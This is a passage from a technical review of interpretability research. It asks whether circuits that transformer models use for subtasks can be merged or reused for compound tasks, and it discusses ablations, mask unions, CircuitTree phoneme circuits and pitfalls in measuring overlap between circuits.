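| IOI | S-Inhibition | −33 | −32 | +1 |
| Greater-than | Previous-token | 0 | 0 | −6 |
| Greater-than | Task-specific | −69 | −1 | −5 |
| Successor | Previous-token | −28 | – | −58 |
| Successor | Task-specific | −38 | −81 | −2 |
| Variable binding | Previous-token | −6 | −32 | −38 |
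| Variable binding | Task-specific | +37 | −27 | −9 |

All three models rank the correct name above the incorrect one on at least 99.6% of IOI prompts, but they depend on different heads. Pythia has a name mover with a sharper attention pattern than any in the other two models, yet removing its name movers improves accuracy. According to Xu, earlier layers have already computed the answer, so these heads merely reflect it.

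That explanation may be incomplete. Removing Pythia's name movers and S-Inhibition heads together lowered accuracy by 53 points, compared with 33 for removing the S-Inhibition heads alone. The name movers therefore seem to help when the S-Inhibition heads are missing, much like the backup heads in GPT-2 small.

On the variable-binding task, removing the five selected heads from Pythia raised its accuracy from 49% to 86%, and removing any one of them also raised it. Four of the five attend mainly to the first token of the prompt, and Xu thinks their output interferes with the task. A researcher who looked only at the heads' attention to the right city would have mistaken them for part of the mechanism.

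Accuracy can also understate a head's contribution. Removing OLMoE's S-Inhibition heads barely changed its accuracy on IOI, but it cut the correct name's lead over the wrong one from 3.95 to 0.95. The large drop for OLMo on the successor task overstates the contribution of the five selected heads, because all five are in the first layer, and removing five random heads from that layer lowered accuracy by 58 points on average.

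The most consistent pattern is in OLMoE, where removing previous-token heads did the most damage on three of the four tasks. Xu proposes that models of this type build many compound tasks on the same previous-token heads. This would be a form of reuse, but the evidence comes from one such model. On the greater-than task, the difference is about one point, and Xu removed eight previous-token heads but only five task-specific ones.

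Xu concludes that the method for finding circuits carries over between models but the circuits do not. The circuits differ less than Xu suggests, since OLMo and OLMoE both depend most on previous-token heads for variable binding, with similar losses. It is also unclear why GPT-2 small preferred the correct name on only 57% of IOI prompts in Xu's tests, when Wang and colleagues measured a strong average preference for it in the same model on very similar sentences.

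## Can subtask circuits be joined into a working whole?

Researchers can start with the parts and try to build a working mechanism from them, rather than look for familiar parts inside an existing one. The simplest such experiment joins two circuits and checks whether each can still do its own task. Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) did this in GPT-2 small with their mask-learning method, DiscoGP, in *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*.

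### Grammar circuits in pairs

DiscoGP masks weights and edges together and sets everything outside the masks to zero. Yu and colleagues call the result a sheaf, but it is a circuit in the sense used here. They extracted circuits for six tasks from BLiMP, a collection of sentence pairs that test grammar. In each task, the model chooses between two words, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. The circuits contain 0.2% to 1.6% of the model's weights and 1.7% to 6.2% of its edges.

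They then formed the union of every pair of circuits, 15 in all, and tested each union on the tasks of both its circuits. The last column gives the lowest and highest accuracy across the five unions that include the task's circuit.

| Task | Example | Circuit alone | In unions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pronoun gender | Katherine can't help *herself* / *himself* | 99.0% | 91.3–94.0% |
| Pronoun number | Susan revealed *herself* / *themselves* | 100% | 80.3–98.0% |
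| Noun number | Raymond is selling this *sketch* / *sketches* | 94.7% | 92.3–99.7% |
| Irregular nouns | Laurie hasn't lifted those *cacti* / *cactus* | 95.3% | 90.5–100% |
| Nouns after adjectives | Rebecca was criticizing those good *documentaries* / *documentary* | 96.0% | 90.3–94.4% |
| Irregular nouns after adjectives | Some waiters broke this lost *foot* / *feet* | 95.7% | 91.2–94.9% |

On average, accuracy fell from 96.8% to 93.3%. The largest loss came from joining the circuits for pronoun number and irregular nouns, which reduced accuracy on pronoun number from 100% to 80.3%. The same union raised accuracy on irregular nouns from 95.3% to 100%.

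These unions performed much better than the string-editing ones, some of which lost nearly all of their accuracy on an original task. This is possibly because Yu and colleagues used zeros as replacement values, so neither task supplied constants to the union. They reject averages as too similar to the real activations. For three groups of tasks, the cosine similarity between averages and real activations was 0.88 to 0.95, compared with 0.56 to 0.60 for random replacements. Part of that similarity could come from a fixed offset that carries no information about the task, but it still shows how much of the original signal an average can leave in place.

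The experiment shows that two circuits can coexist. It doesn't test whether they can work together, because choosing between "herself" and "themselves" isn't a step in choosing between "cacti" and "cactus". Yu and colleagues suggest that unions of circuits could also perform more complex tasks, but they didn't test any. They also report no control in which random parts are added to a circuit, so the result may show mainly that the circuits still work when extra parts are added.

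*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) ran the reverse experiment, extracting a single circuit from a mixture of prompts for two tasks. This circuit was about as faithful to each task as a circuit extracted for that task alone, although the single-task circuits did badly on each other's tasks. For example, an arithmetic circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on the other task, and that task's circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.12 on arithmetic. The paper concludes that the joint circuit combines parts of two distinct mechanisms. A circuit's high faithfulness to two tasks is therefore no evidence that the tasks are connected.

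### Circuits for 39 speech sounds

In *CircuitTree*, Wei and colleagues tried to join many more circuits and use them for a task that no single circuit performs alone. They worked with HuBERT, a 12-layer transformer that turns recorded speech into vectors. Their recordings are of 20 English speakers pronouncing syllables made of a consonant and a vowel, in either order.

The researchers used DiscoGP to extract a circuit for each of 15 vowels and 24 consonants. Each circuit performs a yes-or-no classification, such as whether a recording contains a particular vowel. HuBERT doesn't output yes-or-no classifications, so they averaged its vectors over the recording and added a linear layer that turns the average into a score. A score above a threshold counts as a yes.

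To identify which of several vowels a recording contains, they choose the vowel whose circuit score exceeds its threshold by the most. They can do this with each circuit running in its own copy of HuBERT. The question is how much of the circuits they can merge before the answers get worse.

Mondorf and colleagues ran their main string-editing experiments on a trained transformer and used toy models made with Tracr only to validate their method, although Wei and colleagues and Yu and colleagues both state that the experiments were limited to these toy models.

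### Why plain unions failed

Wei and colleagues found that plain unions of two vowel circuits identified vowels much less accurately than the separate circuits did, and they give two reasons for this.

The first is density domination. Some circuits keep 2% to 3% of the weights, and others keep 15% to 20%. In a union of a sparse circuit and a dense one, most of the weights come from the dense circuit, so the union behaves like the dense circuit.

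To correct for this, the researchers rescale the masks. Let $d_i(k)$ be the share of entries that circuit $i$ keeps in matrix $k$, and $N$ the number of circuits. The scale factor for circuit $i$ is

$$\sigma_i(k) = \mathrm{clip}\!\left(\frac{t(k)}{d_i(k)},\ [0.05,\ 5]\right), \qquad t(k) = \left(\prod_{n=1}^{N} d_n(k)\right)^{1/N},$$

where $t(k)$ is the geometric mean of the densities, and clipping keeps the factor between 0.05 and 5. Suppose one circuit keeps 2% of a matrix and another keeps 18%. The geometric mean is $\sqrt{0.02 \times 0.18} = 0.06$, so the factors are 3 for the sparse circuit and 1/3 for the dense one. Density times scale factor is then 0.06 for both. With densities of 1% and 36%, the sparse circuit's factor would be 6, which clipping reduces to 5.

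Rescaling makes the result harder to interpret as a fact about HuBERT. An ordinary mask keeps or removes each weight, but a scale factor of 3 gives a weight a value it never had in the original network, so the merged system is a modified version of HuBERT rather than just a subset of its weights.

The second reason is interference. A weight that one circuit needs can harm another circuit, even when the two are equally dense. Interference probably also explains the largest loss in the grammar experiment, which occurred on the pronoun-number task when Yu and colleagues joined its circuit with the irregular-noun circuit. The pronoun-number circuit has more than five times as many weights, so if density domination were the cause, the loss should have been on the irregular-noun task.

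### Merging one matrix at a time

Rescaling can't prevent interference, so Wei and colleagues merge the circuits only where merging does little harm. They divide each circuit into 193 masks, which the paper calls matrices. Of these, 144 are for weights (six weight matrices and six bias vectors in each of 12 layers) and 49 are for edges.

The algorithm goes through the matrices in the order HuBERT uses them, first for weights and then for edges. For each matrix, it tries replacing the circuits' separate masks with their union. It then measures each circuit's F1 score, which is high only if the circuit detects most of the recordings that contain its phoneme (speech sound) and raises few false alarms. Plain accuracy would be too easy a test, because if all 15 vowels were equally common, a circuit that always answered no would be right 93% of the time.

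The algorithm accepts a shared mask for a matrix only if every circuit's F1 stays within 0.02 of its value before merging. A circuit that started at 0.85, for example, must stay at or above 0.83. Otherwise, the circuits keep their own masks for that matrix. The search is greedy and never reconsiders an accepted merge, so an early merge can use up the tolerance and block a better one later. For pairs of vowels, the method merged about 90% of the matrices, and the merged circuits performed about as well as the separate ones.

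With more than two circuits, the number of tests depends on the order of merging. The simplest schedule adds one circuit at a time to a growing group and tests every circuit in the group again at each addition, so 15 vowels require $2 + 3 + \dots + 15 = 119$ circuit tests per matrix. A balanced schedule merges single circuits into pairs, pairs into groups of four, and so on, which requires 59 tests.

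The balanced schedule produces the tree in the paper's title. Its leaves are the original circuits, and each branching point records which matrices the circuits below it can share. Suppose vowels A and B can share a matrix, but a merger with C and D fails. The tree lets A and B keep sharing, whereas without it the failure could send all four back to their own masks. To find a vowel's mask, the system starts at the top of the tree and moves down until it reaches a level where the merge succeeded, or the vowel's own circuit if none did.

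The table shows how accurately each system identified the correct vowel out of 15. The Kruskal schedule, named after a standard algorithm for building trees, always merges the two most similar groups first.

| System | Vowel accuracy |
|---|---|
| Separate circuits | 82.3% |
| One at a time | 77.9% |
| Balanced | 81.8% |
| Kruskal | 82.2% |
| Full HuBERT, as *CircuitTree* reports it | 86.4% |

The balanced tree scores only half a point lower than the separate circuits. This improves on earlier work, which had joined at most a few circuits at once.

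### The wrong ceiling

The comparison with the full model is misleading because its 86.4% is accuracy on training data, taken from *Sparse Weight and Edge Circuit Discovery in Transformer-based Acoustic Models*, an earlier paper by the same three researchers. The other results in the table are on test data, where the full model with a trained linear layer reached 79.8%. The separate circuits and the balanced tree therefore did slightly better than the network they came from.

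Because these circuits outperform the full model, they don't simply reproduce what it does, which is a problem for anyone who wants to use them to explain HuBERT. The earlier paper suggests that learning a mask provides some of the same adaptation as fine-tuning, and that removing weights may also remove noise.

The paper also reports on circuits extracted from a network with random weights. These identified 77.3% of the vowels in the test data, almost as many as the tree that Wei and colleagues built one circuit at a time. The same procedure gave 89.2% in pretrained HuBERT, so pretraining helps, but much of the ability to tell vowels apart can come from the mask. The comparison with the tree is only approximate, because these circuits each chose among all 15 vowels, while the tree's circuits each made a yes-or-no decision.

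The 89.2% circuit, which does the whole 15-way task, is also a benchmark for assembly. It is seven points more accurate than the balanced tree, but it is also much larger, with 7.6% of HuBERT's weights. Wei and colleagues compare only accuracies, though they could also have measured how much of this circuit lies in the union of the 15 separate vowel circuits.

### How much do the circuits share?

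*CircuitTree* states in its abstract that the final system shares 99.5% of its circuit components. A matrix counts as shared in this figure if at least some phonemes use the same mask for it. All phonemes share a mask for only 30.3% of the matrices. Vowels and consonants have separate trees, so "all" seems to mean all the vowels or all the consonants.

With 193 matrices in each tree, the percentages would correspond to 384 and 117 of 386 matrices. A matrix counts among the 384 if at least two vowels share a mask, even if the other 13 each have their own.

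Circuits that share a mask also didn't necessarily have the same weights before merging. When two circuits merge at a matrix, each receives all the weights that the other kept there. Two circuits with no weights in common could share every matrix if the added weights did little harm to either one's performance. The percentages therefore measure how well the circuits work with each other's weights added, rather than how much they overlapped in HuBERT. Similarity between circuits seems to matter little, since merging the most similar ones first improved accuracy by only 0.4 points over the balanced schedule.

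The savings from merging are also unclear. The vowel system's reported density falls only from 1.13% to 1.10%, and the paper doesn't explain how it calculates these figures or how they fit with circuits that keep up to 20% of the weights. Most matrices still have different masks for different phonemes, so the system has to process a recording separately for those phonemes, at least from the first matrix where their masks differ.

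### Syllables from phonemes

To transcribe syllables, Wei and colleagues add one more circuit, called a gate, which determines whether the consonant or the vowel comes first. The vowel tree then identifies the vowel, the consonant tree identifies the consonant, and a fixed template puts them in the order given by the gate. For a recording of "ba", the trees should output "b" and "a", and the gate should output that the consonant comes first. If the gate instead outputs that the vowel comes first, the same two phonemes give "ab".

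The system transcribes 66.0% of syllables correctly with separate circuits and 64.8% with merged ones, a drop of 1.2 percentage points. The researchers did not use syllable accuracy to decide which matrices to merge, so they did not tune the merger to this test.

They describe syllable transcription as a new capability that none of the 39 circuits has individually. That is true, but the new part lies outside HuBERT, in a short program that combines the two trees' answers. Both trees work from the same recording, and neither receives the other's result. The program would work the same way if a classifier from a different network, or a human listener, replaced the vowel tree. If the errors are independent, the accuracy on syllables is the product of the accuracies for the vowel, the consonant and the order.

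The task was also less new to the phoneme circuits than the phrase "new capability" suggests. Wei and colleagues extracted them from recordings of whole syllables, so every vowel circuit had already learned to pick out its vowel next to a consonant. The paper doesn't describe a test in which the system had to transcribe combinations of phonemes missing from its training data.

To compose circuits internally, a network must carry one circuit's result through its own activations to another circuit or to a component that combines results. Llama-3.1-8B does this when it adds 6 and 8 and then converts 14 to February. When composition happens outside the network, a researcher or a program reads the results and combines them or passes them on, so the requirements for chaining, such as compatible formats and the right order of layers, don't apply.

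The chain that Shi and colleagues built to compute $a(a+b)$ is an intermediate case. Unlike the phoneme circuits, its multiplication circuit depends on the result of its addition circuit, but the researchers transferred that result themselves. They also kept the masks separate instead of forming a union, and ran each circuit with its original weights and no further training. The chain succeeded in 30 trials at each of four strengths of the sparsity penalty, but the circuits could not interfere with each other because they never had to work in the same network at the same time.

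*CircuitTree* therefore provides good evidence that circuits for different phonemes can share masks without losing much accuracy, but no evidence that HuBERT builds syllables out of phoneme circuits. Researchers could test this by training a linear layer to classify whole syllables from HuBERT's vectors, extracting a circuit for that task, and checking whether it contains and uses the circuits for the consonant and the vowel.

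### Forecasting the compound task

A stronger test of assembly would be to predict something about the compound task from the parts alone, because such a prediction can turn out to be wrong. Almost any result can be interpreted as composition after the fact, as happened with the union that unexpectedly learned to echo strings.

Research on task vectors provides a model for such a test. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) studied vectors that make a language model perform a task when researchers add them to its activations. Given the list "Italy, Russia, China, Japan, France", one vector makes the model copy the first item, another makes it copy the last, and a third makes it name the capital of the first. These three predict a fourth:

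$$v_{\text{last capital}} \approx v_{\text{first capital}} + v_{\text{last copy}} - v_{\text{first copy}} .$$

If the prediction is right, the new vector should make the model answer "Paris". The researchers could compare this vector with one extracted directly from the last-capital task. The prediction worked for some tasks but not all, and in a few cases the predicted vector worked better than putting ten examples in the prompt. This is evidence about how a model represents instructions, but it doesn't show which components carry them out.

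*Task-driven Layerwise Additive Activation Intervention* (2025) made a similar comparison for chains. It added a vector for finding antonyms to one for translating English into French, and compared the sum with a vector optimised on ten examples of the combined task. The optimised vector did better, but the sum was competitive. However, a sum is the same whichever subtask comes first. That hardly matters for antonyms and translation, where both orders usually lead to the same word, but it would matter for a task such as adding 10 and then doubling.

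Unions have the same limitation. The union of the reverse and echo circuits contains the same components whichever operation comes first. But reversing "A B C" and then echoing gives "C B A A", while echoing first and then reversing gives "C C B A". A union can predict which components a compound task needs, but not the order of the operations. Something in the prompt, and some component that responds to it, has to determine that order.

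To forecast a compound circuit properly, a researcher would fix the subtask circuits, their sizes and the replacement values before anyone examines the compound task. The researcher also has to specify which circuits to join, because *All Circuits Lead to Rome* found ten circuits for a single grammar task, with only 43 edges common to all of them. For a chain of two subtasks, the forecast might be the union of their circuits without the first circuit's output components and the second's input components. After making the forecast, the researcher would extract the compound circuit and compare the two. The forecast should match the extracted circuit better than forecasts based on the wrong subtasks or on matched random components.

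The other kind of forecast concerns behaviour, and it is most useful when it predicts errors. Any good solution to a compound task produces the right answers, so predicting those answers doesn't distinguish one mechanism from another. But suppose a network reverses "A B C D" incorrectly as "D C A B". If it uses the same circuits when asked to reverse and then echo, it should answer "D C A B B". There is no particular reason to expect that mistake from a network that has learned the combination separately.

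Sheng and Fu came closest to this when they ran unions of subtask circuits on compound proofs. They could go further by using the circuits they already have for four of their five compound tasks to learn which parts of a union tend to drop out and which bridge nodes tend to appear, and then predicting the circuit for the fifth.

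## How far can overlap between circuits be trusted?

A researcher would check a forecast like this by counting the components that the predicted and extracted circuits share. Claims about containment rely on the same kind of count. But two circuits can overlap heavily even when their tasks have little in common, or very little even when the network does the same thing in both.

### Circuits for unrelated tasks

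Li and Subramani measured the overlap between circuits for six mostly unrelated tasks in five open models. The models were two versions each of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. The tasks were two-digit addition, evaluating logical expressions, IOI, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object in the prompt, and two sets of school science questions.

For each task, they scored every component on 1,000 prompts with EAP-IG. The top 10% of components on a prompt formed that prompt's circuit, and the components that appeared in at least half of these prompt circuits formed the task's circuit. They also scored components with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the ordinary gradient with one that passes the whole output score back from layer to layer. They did all of this twice, once with heads and MLP blocks as components and once with MLP neurons.

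When the researchers used EAP-IG to find circuits made of whole heads and blocks, the circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. In the Gemma models, the circuits for logical expressions and IOI were identical. On average, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy by an extra 56% of its original value, compared with removing random components of the same types. But removing another task's circuit lowered accuracy almost as much. The table shows how many more percentage points of accuracy a task lost when the researchers removed its own circuit instead of another task's.

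| Components | Scoring method | Extra loss, replaced by zeros | Extra loss, replaced by averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| MLP neurons | EAP-IG | 29.4 | 36.1 |
| MLP neurons | RelP | 26.8 | 30.7 |

Most of the shared components are MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, all six circuits share 17 components, of which 14 are MLP blocks, although only 28 of the model's 700 components are MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attends mainly to the beginning-of-text token. The other two attend to relevant parts of the prompt whatever the task.

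In Gemma 2 2B, the top 10% is 24 components, and nearly all of those that EAP-IG selects are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so any two sets of 24 must share at least 22, which gives an IoU of at least 0.85 whatever the tasks are.

Random sets of components are too weak a baseline for judging overlap. In Llama-3.2-3B, the addition circuit has 57 components and shares an average of 26 with circuits for other tasks. If every component were equally likely to be in a circuit, they would share about 5. Addition can therefore overlap with tasks such as IOI at five times the chance level. Overlap is evidence of assembly only if a compound circuit overlaps more with its subtask circuits than with circuits for unrelated tasks in the same model.

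Li and Subramani criticise earlier studies, including the string-editing experiment, for treating shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm without checking whether every task needs those components. The criticism applies less directly to the string-editing masks because they cover single activations, and at the neuron level Li and Subramani found IoUs of at most 0.19, except between the two sets of science questions. But the string operations share a format and an alphabet, and the network learned only these operations. Most pairs of their circuits had an IoU of 0.20 to 0.30, so that range is a better baseline than random activations for the 0.36 to 0.42 between reverse, swap and shift.

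Low overlap between two tasks is also hard to interpret when the components are neurons, because two prompts for the same task may select mostly different ones. With EAP-IG, the task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of a prompt's circuit when the components were heads and blocks, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. In Gemma 2 2B, circuits made of learned features behaved much like the neuron circuits.

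The shared components may also reflect real reuse. Li and Subramani suggest that MLP blocks perform general operations, such as supplying stored knowledge, that many tasks require. Such reuse wouldn't show which subtasks make up a compound task. Some components are more specific, even at the level of heads and blocks. Removing the components found only in the addition circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on the other tasks. None of the six tasks requires a multi-step answer, so the study provides a baseline for compound tasks but doesn't test one.

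The scoring method can also affect a circuit more than the task does. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an average IoU of 0.23, well below the 0.56 between EAP-IG circuits for different tasks. The choice between zeros and averages had a similar effect on the string-editing circuits.

### Several circuits for one task

A search can also find two circuits for the same task that have almost nothing in common. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* did this deliberately, using DiscoGP to learn masks over the edges of GPT-2. Each edge $e$ has an adjustable number $l_e$, and the larger it is, the more likely the mask is to keep the edge. After finding a first circuit $R$, the researchers trained a new mask with an added penalty,

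$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{overlap}} = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{e \in R} \sigma(l_e),$$

where $E$ is the set of all edges and $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function. The sum covers only edges in $R$, so the new mask pays extra for every edge it takes from the first circuit. The rest of DiscoGP's training objective stays the same.

The table shows two circuits that they found for IOI in this way.

| | First circuit | Second circuit |
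|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Share of all edges | 3.56% | 3.97% |
| Accuracy of the circuit | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the model without it | 46.2% | 45.8% |

The circuits share 96 edges, an IoU of 4.1%, which the researchers describe as close to chance. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 edges, an IoU of about 1.9%.

Both circuits perform the same task. If the first had come from a subtask and the second from a compound task, the bridge fraction would be 1,193/1,289, or 0.93, which would suggest that the compound task needed almost entirely new connections. Low overlap between a compound circuit and its subtask circuits may likewise depend on which of several possible circuits each search returned.

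The researchers continued until they had 20 circuits for IOI, and the set of edges they all shared kept shrinking. They also found a circuit with only three edges, and the search still found good circuits when they excluded any one of the three. They argue that the number of possible subgraphs grows so fast with a network's size that a task is unlikely to have only one sparse circuit.

They distinguish these circuits from backups, which become active only when others fail. The removal results suggest that the second circuit is not a simple backup, but this evidence is weak because DiscoGP optimizes circuits to produce such results. Removing the first circuit leaves 93% of the second circuit's edges in place, yet the model then does no better than guessing between the two names. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both circuits, or what remains of the damaged model may interfere with the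 second circuit.

The intact model may not use all of these circuits. Accuracy here only requires the right name to score higher than the wrong one, and the researchers set all other edges to zero. A trained mask might pass this test by creating a function rather than finding one the model uses, as masks on random networks can. The three-edge circuit makes this more plausible, since the IOI circuit worked out by hand has 26 heads with several roles. Comparing each circuit's errors and score differences with the full model's would be a stricter test.

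### Overlap created by ties

The way researchers turn scores into a list of components can also produce overlap. Sheng and Fu compared two of their Lean models after reinforcement learning, one dense and one 75% sparse. For each task, they counted the selected connections that passed through each of the 1,024 attention heads, listed the ten heads with the highest counts in each model, and calculated the IoU of the two lists.

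The average was 0.666 on problems that both models solved and 0.554 on near misses, but these values depended largely on how the program broke ties. Many heads had equal counts, and the program chose among them in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu instead chose at random among tied heads, using the same circuits and counts, the averages fell to 0.028 and 0.027. The higher averages therefore don't show that the models rely on many of the same heads.

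Suppose the same 180 heads tie for the highest count in both models, and a program lists ten of them for each model. If it picks the first ten in numerical order, the two lists will be identical and the IoU will be 1. If it picks ten at random for each list, the lists will share about 0.56 heads on average, and the IoU will be about 0.03. The counts don't favour any of the 180 heads, so the perfect overlap comes entirely from the numbering.

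An ordinary significance test did not reveal the problem. Sheng and Fu also compared the overlap with that of random lists drawn from the 31 heads that appeared on at least one observed list for the solved problems. The random lists had an average IoU of 0.199, so the observed IoU of 0.666 looked far above chance ($p < 0.001$). But the random lists were not a suitable baseline because they did not follow the same selection rule as the real lists, which favoured low-numbered heads among the tied ones.

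The choice of baseline mattered for connections as well. Sheng and Fu grouped connections by layer, the types of component they join, and whether those components belong to subtask or compound circuits. On solved problems, the ten highest-scoring groups in the two models had an IoU of 0.163. This was somewhat above the 0.126 expected if every group were equally likely to make the top ten ($p = 0.04$), but not clearly above the 0.155 expected under a score-weighted baseline, where higher-scoring groups were more likely to make it ($p = 0.32$). The dense model did overlap more than expected with models at other sparsity levels. With the 50% sparse model, for example, the IoU was 0.326, compared with a score-weighted baseline of 0.186.

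They also ranked heads by how much ablating each one changed the model's loss, using a dense and a sparse model from another training seed. The top-ten lists had an average IoU of 0.006 over nine tasks, which would result if the models shared one head on one task and none on the other eight.

These results compare two networks, and there is little reason to expect heads with the same number to do the same job in both. Subtask and compound circuits come from one network, so low overlap between models is no evidence against reuse within a model. Ties can affect any study that compares the top few components, especially if the scores are simple counts, but they don't affect masks that can include any number of components.

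### Backups that hide reuse

Overlap can also be too low because the circuits are incomplete. Chen and colleagues explain this with three kinds of gate. A component behind an AND gate needs all its inputs to work, while a component behind an OR gate needs only one. Behind an ADDER gate, each input contributes separately.

In their toy network, $B_1$ needs both $A_1$ and $A_2$, $B_2$ needs either $A_3$ or $A_4$, and the output adds $B_1$ and $B_2$. The smallest faithful circuit keeps both inputs to $B_1$ but only one input to $B_2$. The smallest set of connections whose removal destroys the output instead includes both inputs to $B_2$ but only one input to $B_1$, because cutting either $A_1$ or $A_2$ disables $B_1$. Two studies of the same network could therefore report different circuits because one tested for faithfulness and the other for the effect of removal.

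The same ambiguity affects comparisons between tasks. Suppose a string-editing network has two heads, $H_1$ and $H_2$, that copy letters, and a component $D$ that can use letters from either. Reversing a string also requires $R$, and doubling its last letter also requires $E$. A search for small circuits may keep a different copying head for each task.

| Circuits | Reverse | Double the last letter | IoU |
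|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest faithful | $H_1, D, R$ | $H_2, D, E$ | 1/5 = 0.20 |
| Complete | $H_1, H_2, D, R$ | $H_1, H_2, D, E$ | 3/5 = 0.60 |

The network uses the same copying mechanism for both tasks, but the overlap between the smallest circuits is only a third of the overlap between the complete ones. If there were a third copying head, $H_3$, the search for the compound circuit might return $\{H_3, D, R, E\}$. $H_3$ would be a bridge node, and the bridge fraction would be 0.25, although $H_3$ does nothing that the other two heads don't. Removing $H_3$ would not affect the compound task. Sheng and Fu saw no effect from removing several of their sets of bridge nodes, and backups are one possible reason.

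Chen and colleagues tested how much this arbitrary choice matters by extracting 30 circuits with different random seeds. They compared the usual patching direction with their combination of both directions. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, two circuits differed on more edges on average with the usual direction than with the combination. The increase was about 90 edges with Edge Pruning, 22 with ACDC and 5 with attribution patching. Attribution patching has the smallest increase because it usually misses every branch of an OR gate, which leaves no branch to be chosen at random. A method can therefore return nearly the same circuit each time and still leave out the backups.

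In the IOI circuit, OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, such as several heads that all copy names, while AND gates usually joined components with different functions. This supports the idea that OR gates represent backups. The classification compares the circuits found by two searches, one in each patching direction, and works only if those circuits are about the same size. Otherwise, some ADDER connections will look like AND or OR connections.

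Knowing the gates might also help researchers join circuits. Suppose one task's circuit includes a connection that has to be removed for another task. If the connection is only one branch of an OR gate in the first task, a researcher could drop it and keep another branch. Chen and colleagues suggest this as future work. It might reduce the interference in some unions, but nobody has yet shown that it does.

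### Repeated extraction and tests of function

Consistent extraction does not rule out alternative circuits. In the string-editing experiment, five runs for prepend produced identical masks. But Chen and colleagues attribute the randomness of Edge Pruning to the starting values of the mask, and most runs in that experiment used the same starting value throughout, which would remove this source of variation. The five runs also had no penalty pushing them towards a different circuit.

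Sheng and Fu repeated extractions on their own models and found an IoU of 0.78 to 0.80 between the ten highest-scoring groups of connections from each run. Choosing at random from the candidate groups gave about 0.6 in the dense model and 0.75 to 0.77 in the sparse model, so nearly all of the apparent consistency in the sparse model would arise by chance. The order of the groups was more informative, with repeated extractions scoring 0.86 to 0.88 on a measure of agreement between rankings, compared with about 0.4 for random orders.

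A better reply is that some of the evidence for reuse doesn't depend on overlap. Feucht and colleagues copied activations from "6+8=" into a question about months, and the model answered "February". This result doesn't rely on comparing two circuits, so it would hold even if the model had ten other faithful circuits for addition. The same is true of the swap from Texas to California in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

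Such experiments test functional reuse more directly, but they don't necessarily identify the components responsible. A negative result is also ambiguous, because the researcher may have changed the wrong activations or a backup component may have supplied the original value. Overlap can help once an experiment has established what a part of the network does. For example, all 16 month neurons that Feucht and colleagues found were also among their 28 addition neurons. The layer has about 14,000 neurons, so 16 chosen at random would include about 0.03 of the 28 on average. A stricter comparison would use an unrelated task for which the model writes its answer in the same layer.

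### Controls for a sound comparison

Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report which kind of circuit they extracted, the extraction rule and its threshold, how they scored components and broke ties, the random baseline, and the level at which they compared circuits. This makes a result easier to check, but a claim about assembly also needs controls:

- Extract the subtask and compound circuits from the same network, with the same kind of component, replacement values and extraction method. Compare them at similar sizes and levels of faithfulness.
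- Measure the compound circuit's overlap with circuits for unrelated tasks, preferably ones with the same prompt format. Also compare it with random sets matched by layer and component type.
- Extract each circuit several times with different seeds, starting values and samples of prompts. Then search for alternatives with an overlap penalty, and check whether they reproduce the full model's errors as well as its correct answers.
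- Look for backups by patching in both directions, or by removing a circuit and searching the remainder for another one.
- Break ties at random many times, and apply the same selection rule to the random baseline.

Overlap with unrelated tasks gives a floor, and overlap between repeated extractions for the same task gives a rough ceiling. If the circuits are of similar size, a researcher can place the measured overlap between them:

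$$\frac{O_{\text{subtask}} - O_{\text{unrelated}}}{O_{\text{repeat}} - O_{\text{unrelated}}} .$$

For example, suppose a compound circuit has an IoU of 0.62 with a subtask circuit and 0.56 with unrelated circuits, and two extractions of the compound circuit have an IoU of 0.80 with each other. The result is (0.62 − 0.56)/(0.80 − 0.56) = 0.25, so the overlap with the subtask circuit is only a quarter of the way from the floor (0.56) to the ceiling (0.80), even though 0.62 looks substantial on its own.

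Researchers should also test the subtask circuit's function by removing it while the model performs the compound task, and compare the damage with that from removing equally large circuits for unrelated tasks. For a chain, the test that replaces the intermediate value needs the same control. Removing an unrelated circuit should not stop the answer from changing with the new value.
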